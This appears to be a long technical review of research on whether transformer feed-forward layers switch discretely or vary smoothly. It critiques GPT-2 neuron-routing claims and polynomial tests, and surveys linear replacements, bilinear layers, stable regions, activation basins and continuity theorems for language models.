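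The *Prox* result is weaker evidence for gating than it looks. If random numbers are drawn from a normal distribution, with no gates, the largest 30 per cent already account for 78 per cent of the sum of squares. In a layer of Qwen3-8B, the channel outputs followed a more sharply peaked distribution, close to a Laplace distribution, for which the share is 88 per cent. This distribution has a single peak at zero, whereas a switch would be expected to produce two clusters. For these layers, I think "many small contributions and a few large ones" is a better description than "mostly off".

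### From sparse firing to routing

A sparse ReLU layer literally routes its input, because about 83 neurons determine the output of a typical T5-Base layer and the rest contribute nothing. A stronger claim is that neurons fire in fixed groups, each for its own kind of input, which would give the layer a modest number of alternative paths.

Engineers look for such groups to reduce the computation needed for each token. MoEfication (2021) splits a trained feed-forward layer into groups of neurons, called experts, and adds a router that runs only a few of them for each token. *DOT-MoE* (2026) identifies assigning neurons to groups as the main difficulty and learns the assignment under a limit on group size. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) groups neurons that often fire together and builds the router from the original gate weights, without training.

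How much computation a router can save by skipping idle groups of neurons depends on how strongly neurons fire together. Suppose 2.7 per cent of neurons fire and the groups are random sets of 32. If neurons fire independently, about 58 per cent of groups contain at least one active neuron, so the router could skip only the other 42 per cent. If the neurons in each group always fired together, it could skip 97 per cent.

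The evidence for natural groups of neurons is mixed. According to *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of splitting LLaMA's layers in 2024 and found that random groups worked best. But a model that trains further after the split can reorganise its neurons to suit any grouping, so this result doesn't prove that the original layers had no natural groups. *MLPMoE* (2025) splits a layer into branches and adds their outputs together, without training or sample data. Any split reproduces the original layer when every branch runs, so only leaving branches out can show whether the groups are meaningful.

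In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) tested whether a new mixture of experts can imitate an existing dense layer. He trained small networks to reproduce the middle feed-forward layer of three language models with up to 410 million parameters. For the same number of active neurons, mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts could imitate the layer more accurately than dense networks. This advantage largely disappeared when he replaced the layer's real inputs with random Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance.

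This control shows that the advantage depends on the inputs as well as the layer. Boix-Adsera's theorems show the same dependence for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and makes no decisions. If each input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, a mixture of d single-neuron experts with one active at a time computes the function exactly, while a dense layer needs at least d neurons. For Gaussian inputs, no mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons approximates the function well, unless the number of ways to combine experts is extremely large.

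Passing the imitation test shows that each input combines a few items from a long list, so a specialised copy of the layer can ignore the others. A purely linear layer can also pass, so passing doesn't show that the original layer routes anything. Finding routing there requires examining the layer's own neurons, as Balogh does for GPT-2, and intervening on whole groups of them.

### Does noise favour on/off responses?

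Balogh speculates that training might produce switches because a neuron that is clearly on or off might give a reliable signal despite interference between features. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions but seems to represent thousands of features, which is called superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Shannon's theory of communication shows how discrete signals can similarly survive a noisy channel.

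A chain of relays shows why this idea is appealing. A 0 or a 1 passes through 12 stages, each of which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the stages only pass the value on, the standard deviation of the noise grows to about 0.35, and rounding at the end gives the wrong digit about 7 per cent of the time. If every stage rounds to 0 or 1, the error rate is about 3 in a million.

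Thresholds also reduce interference between features in superposition. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 768 dimensions and 50 of them are present, each with strength 1. The reading for an absent feature is then noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26. That is small for one feature, but the squared readings of the 9,950 absent features add up to about 12 times those of the 50 present ones. Subtracting 0.5 from every reading and applying a ReLU cuts this ratio from about 12 to about 0.27.

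But the ReLU only sets weak inputs to zero. Above the threshold, its output still grows with the input, so this calculation supports a neuron that is flat only below the threshold, not a switch, which is flat on both sides. Flattening the output above the threshold as well helps if a feature is simply present or absent, but it destroys information if the feature's strength matters. Li and colleagues provide some experimental support for the one-sided version. When they kept the graded values of the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, their models became more robust to corrupted inputs and wrong training labels.

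Discrete signals aren't always the best response to noise either. Communication theory gives a counterexample in which a source produces normally distributed numbers and the channel carries one number for each, adding normally distributed noise. Sending each number directly, at a suitable scale, then minimizes the average squared error. The argument for rounding assumes that the receiver needs a yes or no.

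Adding random noise to the inputs of a network's sigmoid units during training can make it produce binary codes. With noise of standard deviation 1, inputs of ±1 end up on the wrong side of zero 16 per cent of the time, and inputs of ±4 only 0.003 per cent. Training therefore pushes the inputs away from zero, to where the sigmoid is almost flat and its output is close to 0 or 1. The output of a ReLU or GELU neuron has no upper limit, so it can overcome the same noise by growing larger while staying graded.

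The same text produces the same interference from superposition every time, so later layers can learn to subtract part of it. Unlike a relay in a chain, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the original signal can remain available to later layers.

Balogh himself suggests that a small layer may instead switch sharply only because it has too few neurons for a smoother response. Consistent with this, he finds weaker switching in larger GPT-2 models. But the noise account could also explain that result, unless the larger models store more features, because the overlap between two random directions shrinks from about 0.036 in 768 dimensions to 0.028 in the 1,280 dimensions of GPT-2 Large. Separating the two explanations would require changing the number of neurons while keeping the residual stream width and the training data fixed.

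## Binary routing in GPT-2: the claim and the polynomial test

Noise or limited width can explain switches in GPT-2 Small only if the model has them. The case that it does rests mainly on two sole-author preprints by Balogh from March and April 2026. Both concentrate on one feed-forward layer, layer 11, the last of the model's twelve (numbered from 0).

### Seven neurons and an exception

In the March paper, Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model. He measured how nonlinear the layer was on each token by the distance between its output and the prediction of the best single linear map. He counted a neuron as firing when its GELU output exceeded 0.1. Then he looked for neurons whose firing rates differed most between the least nonlinear quarter of the tokens and the most nonlinear twentieth.

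Of the eight neurons that stood out, seven fire on 75 to 99 per cent of the nearly linear tokens but on only 16 to 26 per cent of the most nonlinear ones. The eighth, neuron 2123, does the reverse, with rates of 0.4 and 80.7 per cent. Balogh interprets the seven as a committee whose agreement means that a token needs no special treatment, and neuron 2123 as an exception handler that fires when agreement breaks down. The table groups the tokens by how many of the seven fire. The last column gives the rise in perplexity when he set the whole layer's output to zero at the tokens in each group.

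| How many of the seven fire | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Length of layer output | Perplexity rise without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

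The pattern comes from training. In an untrained copy of the model, neuron 2123 fired on about 78 per cent of tokens regardless of how many of the seven fired, and the length of the output didn't vary. The seven neurons also respond to something in common. If they fired independently at their observed rates, all seven would be silent on about 23 of the 500,000 tokens, but they were all silent on 11,358.

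Balogh also drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven frequently firing neurons and one rarely firing neuron. The firing rate of neuron 2123 drops by 94.3 percentage points from the top row of the table to the bottom, compared with at most 53.5 points in any random set. But this comparison favours the real set, because Balogh picked its members from 3,072 neurons for their large shifts in firing rate and did no such search for the random sets. A fairer control would be to run the same search on another contrast between tokens, such as nouns against verbs, and check whether the resulting neurons form an equally steep gradient.

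### A switch or a gradient

Balogh calls the relation between neuron 2123 and the seven a hard if/else, because neuron 2123 is 93 to 98 per cent mutually exclusive with each of them. This figure is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, among those on which at least one does. A rare neuron and a common one score high on this measure even if they fire independently. Neuron 2123 fires on 11.3 per cent of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3 per cent. If they were independent, both would fire on 8.8 per cent of tokens and at least one on 80.8 per cent, which gives an exclusivity of 89 per cent, compared with the observed 95.7 per cent.

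The same counts show that the pair is not a hard if/else. If it were, neuron 2 would fire on almost none of the tokens where neuron 2123 fires. It fires on about 32 per cent of them, and on about 84 per cent of the rest. Each of the seven neurons fires on between 15 and 40 per cent of the tokens where neuron 2123 fires.

A switch between two ways of processing should also sort the tokens into two groups, one where nearly all of the seven fire and one where almost none do. Instead, the second column of the table has a single peak, at six, and 72 per cent of the tokens lie between the extremes. The number of the seven that fire does help predict whether neuron 2123 fires, but the relation is gradual. In a third of the cases where neuron 2123 fires, at least three of the seven fire too. Guessing that it fires whenever at most two of them do would be wrong on about 6 per cent of tokens, while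 guessing that it never fires would be wrong on 11 per cent.

Each of the seven neurons could still be a sharp switch for its own property of the text, with only the number firing being graded. The March paper offers a check, because Balogh repeated the analysis with different firing thresholds to show that the pattern didn't depend on his choice of 0.1. If a neuron is always either clearly off or clearly on, its firing rate should hardly depend on the threshold. But raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1.0 cut the firing rate of neuron 2123 from 13.1 to 6.2 per cent, and the average rate of the seven from 79.2 to 23.4 per cent.

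So when one of the seven neurons has an output above 0.01, that output is below 1 about 70 per cent of the time. For a GELU, u · Φ(u), outputs in this range come from inputs u between about 0.02 and 1.15, where the gate value Φ(u) lies between 0.51 and 0.87. These gates are usually partly open, so Balogh's own figures for these neurons count against his suggestion that the trained network uses the flat regions of the GELU and avoids the transition between them.

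The binarisation result is also weaker than it first appears. Balogh used the activations of eight neurons to predict whether a token was among the most nonlinear quarter of tokens. On/off values gave 79.2 per cent accuracy and graded values 78.8 per cent. Always answering "no" gives 75 per cent, so the on/off values removed about 17 per cent of that baseline's errors and the graded values about 15 per cent. Two weak predictors can easily perform alike because both lack most of the relevant information. When the target was the length of the layer's output, graded values explained 36 per cent of the variance and on/off values 22 per cent, so binarisation lost about two-fifths of the explained variance.

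### What removing neurons shows

The removal experiment is better evidence because it changes the network instead of only observing it. Removing the layer has about four times as much effect when none of the seven fire as when all of them do. But setting the layer's output to zero removes its linear contribution as well as its nonlinear one. The removed vector is also 2.8 times as long in the top row of the table as in the bottom row, so we should expect a larger effect whether the layer switches or varies smoothly. Replacing the layer with its best linear map at each level would test whether those tokens need nonlinear processing.

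In the same data, most of the layer's total benefit comes from tokens on which at least five of the seven fire, although on the routing account the layer should hardly matter for these tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so we can total the benefit by converting each row back into loss and adding up the rows. These tokens account for about 61 per cent of the total, and tokens on which none of the seven fire account for about 5 per cent.

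The April paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), argues that the layer harms predictions on these tokens and suggests that skipping it there would improve them. When all seven fire, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.020. In the March paper, however, removing the layer on such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1 per cent. Both results can be true, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the layer lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.85 in one place and raises it from 0.001 to 0.01 in another. The average probability falls by about 0.02, but the average loss falls by 1.1. The model was trained to minimise this logarithmic loss, and by that measure the layer helps.

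Silencing neuron 2123 alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, and forcing it on when all seven agree has no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that it works like a vote counter, which displays the result of an election but doesn't decide it. Silencing it together with 19 other neurons that he considers part of the exception handler raised perplexity by 2.1 per cent, while removing the whole layer in the March experiments raised it by 16.9 per cent. These 20 neurons are less than 1 per cent of the layer's 3,072, but they account for about an eighth of its effect.

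The architecture limits what any of these neurons could route. All the neurons in a feed-forward layer receive the same input at the same time, so none of them can turn another on or off. A neuron in an early layer could still affect later layers, but layer 11 is the last, followed only by a normalisation step and the conversion to word probabilities. Neuron 2123 can therefore signal that a token is unusual, but no later layer can use that signal. Any routing in this layer has to consist of the on/off pattern as a whole.

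### Conflicting figures

*Darkness Visible* presents the layer as a readable program with 27 named neurons and about 3,040 others that are hard to interpret. It also argues that neurons which earlier researchers credited with storing facts belong to the routing program. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh silenced the 20 neurons with the most influence on the answer, and the probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. This suggests that those neurons normally lower that probability, which is a reason to doubt that they store the answer, but it doesn't show that they act as switches.

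Several of the April figures are hard to reconcile with those from March:

- In March, neuron 2123 had an output above 0.1 on 11.3 per cent of tokens and above 1.0 on 6.2 per cent. In April, its output exceeded 0.1 in absolute value on 70.9 per cent of tokens, and it exceeded 1.0 on 11.3 per cent.
- Neuron 2 fired on 78.3 per cent of tokens in March and 88.4 per cent in April.
- None of the seven fired on 2.3 per cent of tokens in March. In April the figure was 0.1 per cent (206 of 204,800).
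- The March counts imply that neuron 2 fires at about 0.4 times its usual rate when neuron 2123 is on. In April, five of the seven fired at 0.96 to 1.01 times their usual rate during exceptions.

The absolute value probably explains part of this. A GELU dips to about −0.17 for negative inputs, so any input between about −1.5 and −0.25 counts as firing under the April definition, even though the neuron is closer to off than on. But the absolute value can't explain why the share of outputs above 1.0 nearly doubled in the same model on the same corpus.

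The disagreement matters because it casts doubt on what would be the best evidence that neuron 2123 is a switch. The April paper reports two clusters of activations, a large one near 0.3 and a small one above 1.5, with few values in between. But if most tokens had activations near 0.3, far more than 11.3 per cent would have passed the March threshold of 0.1. Balogh has published the code and data for both papers, so someone else could check which figures are right.

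The papers also differ on where the pattern occurs. The March paper finds it in six of the twelve layers, 0 and 7 to 11, while the April paper says that it takes a readable form only in the last layer. The April claim rests on an automatic search for neurons that fire together. The measure for a pair of neurons is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The known group in layer 11 reaches 0.998 on this measure, but the automatic search of the same layer found nothing above 0.123. Because the search missed the known group, its failure to find groups in other layers is weak evidence that none exist there.

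It is also unclear whether larger models have the pattern. Balogh looked for it in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and found it absent in one and weak in the other. This result is the basis for the idea that small layers switch because they lack width, but it is little evidence either way, because he tested the neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights leaves the layer's function unchanged. Because the models were trained separately, neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium is no more related to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small than any other neuron is. A proper test would repeat the search from scratch in each model, and no one appears to have done this for a current large model.

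### The polynomial test

Balogh also argues that the layer can't be a smooth function because polynomials fail to fit it. He subtracted the best linear map from each layer's output, kept the tenth of 100,000 tokens where the remainder was largest, and reduced the 768-dimensional inputs to the 50 directions in which they varied most. He then fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to 70 per cent of these tokens and tested them on the rest. R², the share of variance that the fit explains, never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11.

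Layer 9 might consist of several smooth pieces, each with its own polynomial, so Balogh sorted its tokens into clusters by five methods and fitted a cubic to each cluster. The best cluster reached an R² of 0.021. The only success was for paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic reached an R² of 0.45.

A low score has several possible causes besides switching, and the simplest is too little data. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output, and a full polynomial of degree 7 has about 264 million, but the fit had only about 7,000 tokens. Leaving out products of different variables would cut the degree-7 count to 351, but the polynomial then couldn't represent a simple interaction like x₁x₂. In layer 9 the scores fell as the degree rose, which Balogh attributes to overfitting. Dividing the tokens into clusters leaves even fewer for each fit.

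The reduction to 50 directions is another possible cause. These directions contain over 95 per cent of the variance of the inputs, but the layer's first weight matrix can amplify a direction in which the inputs vary little. If the output depends on the square of a discarded direction, no polynomial in the 50 that were kept will predict it, even if the function is smooth. Balogh found similar scores with 10, 20, 50 and 100 directions, but even 100 leaves out 668. The result does count against the simple possibility that the layer is purely quadratic and weights all directions equally. In that case, the 50 directions would contain about 90 per cent of the variance of its quadratic part, and a fit of degree 2 should have explained much of it.

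A further problem is that low-degree polynomials don't separate switches from other functions. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the best polynomial approximation to a feed-forward layer when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For a linear approximation, the matrix is

A = W₂ D̄ W₁

where D̄ is a diagonal matrix with the average slope of each neuron's activation function. For a ReLU, this is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. The exact layer has D(x), the on/off pattern for the particular input, in the same place. The best linear map therefore holds every gate open by a fixed amount, and it works well when the gates seldom change or when their changes cancel.

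The table shows how single neurons would score under the same method. Each score is the share of variance that the best polynomial explains when x follows a standard normal distribution.

| Function | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), on half the time | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| Step at 0, on half the time | 64% | 64% | 74% |
| ReLU(x − 2), on 2.3% of the time | 9% | 35% | 69% |
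| Step at 2, on 2.3% of the time | 13% | 39% | 59% |
| sin(3x), a wave with no threshold | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3% |

The two rarely firing neurons have similar scores, although one is a perfect switch and the other has a graded output above its threshold. At degree 2, how often a neuron fires affects its score more than whether it switches. The wave has the lowest scores, and it isn't a switch. A layer can therefore fail the polynomial test because its neurons fire rarely, as they do in many trained transformers, or because its output bends many times.

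High scores need the same caution. Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to recognise handwritten digits, and a quadratic explained over 95 per cent of the variance of its output. The first row of the table shows that ReLU neurons with hard corners can produce such a score. Belrose and Rigg also scored the whole output, including the linear part that Balogh removed, and used artificial inputs that imitate the statistics of the digit images.

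To check that the linear approximation captures what the network uses, Belrose and Rigg deleted from the images the input directions that mattered most to the approximation. Deleting four of the 784 directions brought the network's accuracy below 50 per cent, and deleting ten brought it close to chance. Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work. A polynomial of degree n for a layer with k inputs and d neurons needs about d·kⁿ coefficients, so quadratics are the practical limit for transformers.

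### Replacing the layers

A more direct way to test whether a transformer needs switches is to replace its feed-forward layers with linear maps, which have none, and measure the damage. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, an earlier preprint (Balogh, 2026), did this one layer at a time. In GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose by between 1.6 and 12.3 per cent, excluding the first layer, where the damage was catastrophic. In GPT-2 Large, it rose by between 0.38 and 3.7 per cent. The increases were larger in Pythia, another family of language models. In the smallest Pythia model tested, with 162 million parameters, they ranged from 8.6 to 118 per cent across the five layers tested. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest increase was 1.9 per cent, while replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513 per cent.

 

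Replacing the layer with a linear map does little harm, which fits both views. The layer may be only slightly nonlinear, or it may send most tokens down a linear path. To tell these apart, Balogh trained a small classifier to decide, token by token, whether the linear map would be enough. Given one token that needed the full layer and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A token's need for the full layer is hard to predict because he defined it by the loss on the next token, which depends partly on which word happens to follow. But when he sorted the layer's inputs in GPT-2 Medium into 20 clusters, none was consistently linear or consistently nonlinear. Neither method found a clean boundary between the two kinds of token.

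Balogh also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with four of its layers made linear, and perplexity fell by 10.2 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning, the proper comparison, lowered it by 14.8 per cent, so the linear version ended about 5 per cent worse. The 10.2 per cent fall therefore does not show, as Balogh suggests, that the nonlinearity in those layers was harmful. A version that kept the nonlinear path for some tokens lowered perplexity by 17.3 per cent, more than either of the others, which is some support for using the nonlinearity selectively.

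Quadratic layers are a stronger test, because they can replace every feed-forward layer at once. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU function:

FF(x) = P [ (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) ]

Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs, so the layer is exactly quadratic and has no thresholds. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a difference of about 1.6 per cent in perplexity. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336 respectively.

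Pearce and colleagues also removed the gates from a model already trained with them, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Its SwiGLU layers use the gate function v · sigmoid(g v) with a gain g of 1. The researchers gradually lowered g to 0, where the sigmoid always equals one half and the layer becomes bilinear, and then continued training, for 400 million tokens in all. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates, which makes perplexity about 5 per cent higher, and the gap was still shrinking.

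So at these sizes, feed-forward layers can perform nearly as well without thresholds. Ordinary layers may still use their thresholds, since a network trained without them can learn a different solution. Bilinear layers can also make one part of the input control the effect of another. In one of their models, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that became strongly active only when a negation such as "not" coincided with negative sentiment, much like a logical AND. But the product grows in proportion to each factor, so this control is graded. Stacking layers can make it steeper. Ignoring attention and normalisation, six quadratic layers in a row can produce a polynomial of degree 64, which can approximate a fairly sharp step.

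Bilinear models would also provide the control that the polynomial test lacks. One could run Balogh's procedure on a trained bilinear layer and on a layer trained with very steep gates, using the same 50 directions and number of tokens. A low score for GPT-2 would be evidence of switching only if the bilinear layer scored high and the steep one scored low. If the bilinear layer also scored low, the low scores would reflect the shortage of data or the discarded directions.

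## What the output does between two inputs

Researchers use polynomial fits and linear replacements to study feed-forward layers. To test most of the network as a single function, they move an internal vector gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another and record the output along the way. The output changes at a steady rate if the network varies smoothly, but mostly in one short stretch if it switches.

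### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this test on OLMo and Qwen2, two families of open language models, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Let A be the residual stream vector after the first layer at the last token of one prompt, and B the same vector for another prompt. They ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

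A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. At each value they measured d(α), the distance between the resulting last-layer vector and the original one. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Their most likely next words are "quiet" and "a", respectively. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curve for this pair was flat, jumped, then was flat again, and the difference between the scores of the two next words changed in a similar way. The curve was nearly straight for two sentences about a dusty book that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions, while the second two lie in the same one. The output hardly changes within a stable region, but the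 curve can still be straight there because dividing by d(1) stretches even a tiny change to full height.

They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was close to a straight line in untrained models and steepened during training, though the steepening levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) finds that activations cluster mainly by token in Gemma-2-2B and more by meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be unrelated to the Gemma exception, because the paper groups activations by where they lie rather than by the output they produce.

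The greatest slope of each curve shows how steep the jump is. A straight line has slope 1 everywhere. On an S-shaped curve with greatest slope s, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 1.1/s of the path. Some pairs in the smallest Qwen2 model had slopes above 10, so most of the change took about a tenth of the path or less. Normalisation also bends these curves slightly, because it rescales the shortened vectors in the middle of the path. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, this effect gives a slope of only about 1.3.

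The claim that the regions follow meaning has less support. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. But the low-slope pairs have little else in common, such as one that matches a fragment ending in "And when the" with one ending in "how much I am in the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still represents mostly the last token, so A and B start out close together whatever the sentences mean. The mist and dust pair is better evidence, but there were only three such pairs, and all were chosen by hand. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. When the replacement was made after the seventh layer, where the vector has taken in more context, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

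### One jump and many neurons

Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with linear regions. Qwen2 uses SwiGLU, which has no exact linear regions, so they used the sign of each gate to approximate whether it was on or off. They counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last feed-forward layer of the smallest Qwen2 model had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. Typically, hundreds or thousands did, while the output made one jump. They conclude that a stable region is much larger than a linear region and contains many of them.

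The count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where the gates change sign. The input to the last layer also jumps, and most of that layer's gates could change sign together during the jump. The conclusion is probably still right, because the layer just after the replacement receives a steadily changing input, so its gates should change sign at many different values of α, including in the flat stretches. Counting sign changes in each layer along the whole path would settle this. It would also help show whether many neurons produce the jump or merely follow a change in an earlier layer.

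### Barriers between real activations

A straight path between two activations passes through vectors that text may never produce. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether the jumps are related to where real activations lie. They moved the activation along a circle around the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed with the angle. The layers pull nearby vectors together where the output changes slowly and push them apart where it changes fast.

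Real activations from Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models lay in slow stretches, and a fast stretch, or barrier, separated one from another. For comparison, Finlayson and colleagues made artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These also lay in slow stretches, but two of them usually shared one, with no barrier between. In a fresh sample of 128 real pairs, the height of the barrier separated real from artificial pairs almost perfectly. (A randomly chosen real pair had the higher barrier in 94 to more than 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.)

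The comparison with artificial activations suggests that training has placed the steep parts of the function between the activations that text produces, as a switch requires. But barriers appeared between activations drawn at random, so there must be a great many regions. That looks more like a correction towards the nearest familiar state than a choice among a few paths. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the correction mainly to feed-forward layers, as did earlier work by Shinkle and Heimersheim.

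They also found two regions along the direction that separates refusals from compliant answers in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for each kind of answer. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also pushed English responses towards Chinese. Adjusting the size of the push for each activation, so that it landed in the Chinese region, reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19 per cent and increased Chinese ones by 4 per cent compared with a fixed push. So knowing where the boundaries are helps to control the output, though the gain in Chinese tokens is small.

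### Linear regions during training

Studies of linear regions found a similar change during training. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked a network's local complexity, the density of linear regions around a data point. Late in training on classification tasks, after accuracy had levelled off, the regions moved away from the training examples and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The function became smoother around the examples and less smooth at the boundary. The network then became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. The networks included image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* illustrates the same migration in a small network with residual connections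 that classifies handwritten digits.

A function with few region boundaries near an example is close to linear there, but it can still be steep. The gain in robustness suggests that the slope was small as well. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links the late drop in local complexity to weight decay. Under some assumptions about late training, the strength of the decay bounds the local complexity, and networks trained with stronger decay typically had lower local complexity. If this carries over to transformers, weight decay has two opposing effects. It limits the sharpness of attention scores, as described earlier, but it also clears region boundaries from the area around the data.

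### Fractional tokens and blended words

Marro and colleagues draw what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that language models treat a sentence as a continuous function. Besides blending embeddings, they gave tokens a duration. An ordinary token lasts one time step. In the extended attention layer, a token's weight is also proportional to its duration dⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = dⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ dₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. Halving a token's duration has the same effect as lowering its score by ln 2, about 0.69. It also halves the space the token takes up, so four half-duration tokens span two positions. The model needs no retraining.

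When researchers asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions and reduced the duration of the four words, the answer moved from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. On 200 such questions, they counted how many different numbers became the top answer as the duration decreased. Six models gave an average of 2.9, from 1.85 in Mistral to 3.6 in Llama 2, whereas a model that ignored duration would give one. In sums such as 24 + 13, reducing the duration of one number made five of the six models treat it as a single digit at some point in at least 87 per cent of cases. Llama 3, which reads a two-digit number as one token, did so in 26 per cent.

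Marro and colleagues consider these results incompatible with a discrete interpretation of language models. But the results rule out only a model that ignores duration, and duration enters the attention weights directly. A counter made only of sharp thresholds would also go from 4 to 1 through 3 and 2. Counting top answers doesn't measure how steeply the model moves from one to the next.

The blending experiment measured how steeply the answers change between two objects. It used 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions about each pair, and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. For each question, steepness was the greatest slope of the answer's probability divided by the range that the probability covered. The average steepness was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 in Llama 3 to 9.3 in Phi 3. An S-shaped curve with a steepness of 6.2 makes most of its rise in about 18 per cent of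 the path.

The two groups therefore measured fairly similar curves and described them differently. The comparison is rough, because one group measured probabilities and the other measured distances between vectors. Dividing by the range also exaggerates the slope on questions where the answer barely changes. Still, an average of 6.2 is much steeper than the steady change that "smooth" suggests, though a vertical step would be far steeper than even a slope of 10.

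Some blends also gave answers that neither object gives. When Llama 3 was asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, its answer went from red to green to yellow. In 21 per cent of the yes-or-no cases, the probability of an answer went at least 0.05 outside the range between its two end values. This could happen if the path between the inputs passes through a third region, but not if the output is a gradual mixture of two answers.

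Typed words never fall on the steep part of such a curve, because the blends aren't tokens. Internal activations could fall there, but the barriers that Finlayson and colleagues found suggest that most of them lie on the flat parts.

### Long texts that differ in few places

Blending changes one position gradually, whereas the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues concerns changing a few whole tokens in a long text. The theorem requires position encodings to stay bounded (or "compact"). The common sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition, but multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length does not.

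The reason nearby texts must give nearby outputs is that bounded inputs produce bounded attention scores, so no small group of tokens can outweigh an ever larger crowd. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens changes and a head has logit spread δ. At T = 1, the changed tokens can receive at most this share of its attention:

f exp(δ) / (f exp(δ) + 1 − f)

The average spread in Gemma 2B is 5.69. At that spread, one per cent of the tokens can receive up to 75 per cent of the attention, but a single token among ten thousand can receive at most 3 per cent.

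The harder part of the proof concerns the start of the text. In a language model, the second token can attend only to itself and the first, so one early change can completely alter several early positions. Pasten and colleagues show that these positions remain a small fraction of the whole at every layer. The two texts must end in the same token because the last position starts from that token's own embedding, so a difference there would not be averaged out over the other tokens.

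The second theorem, on isolation, concerns infinite sequences. A transformer eventually learns a sequence if, from some length on, it gives the correct next symbol a higher probability than any other symbol by a fixed margin. If it eventually learns the sequence of all zeros, it cannot also eventually learn the sequence with a 1 at every power of two and zeros elsewhere. The ones become so rare that long stretches of the two sequences are nearly identical, so by continuity the transformer predicts 0 for both and is wrong at every later 1. The same argument applies to a 1 in every k-th place if k is large enough, so no transformer of this kind can eventually learn all periodic sequences, although one can learn any finite set of them.

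The theorem applies only if the margin is fixed. A transformer could still predict every symbol correctly with a margin that shrinks towards zero. A model must therefore either fail on some simple sequences or become less and less certain, and the paper's title refers to this choice.

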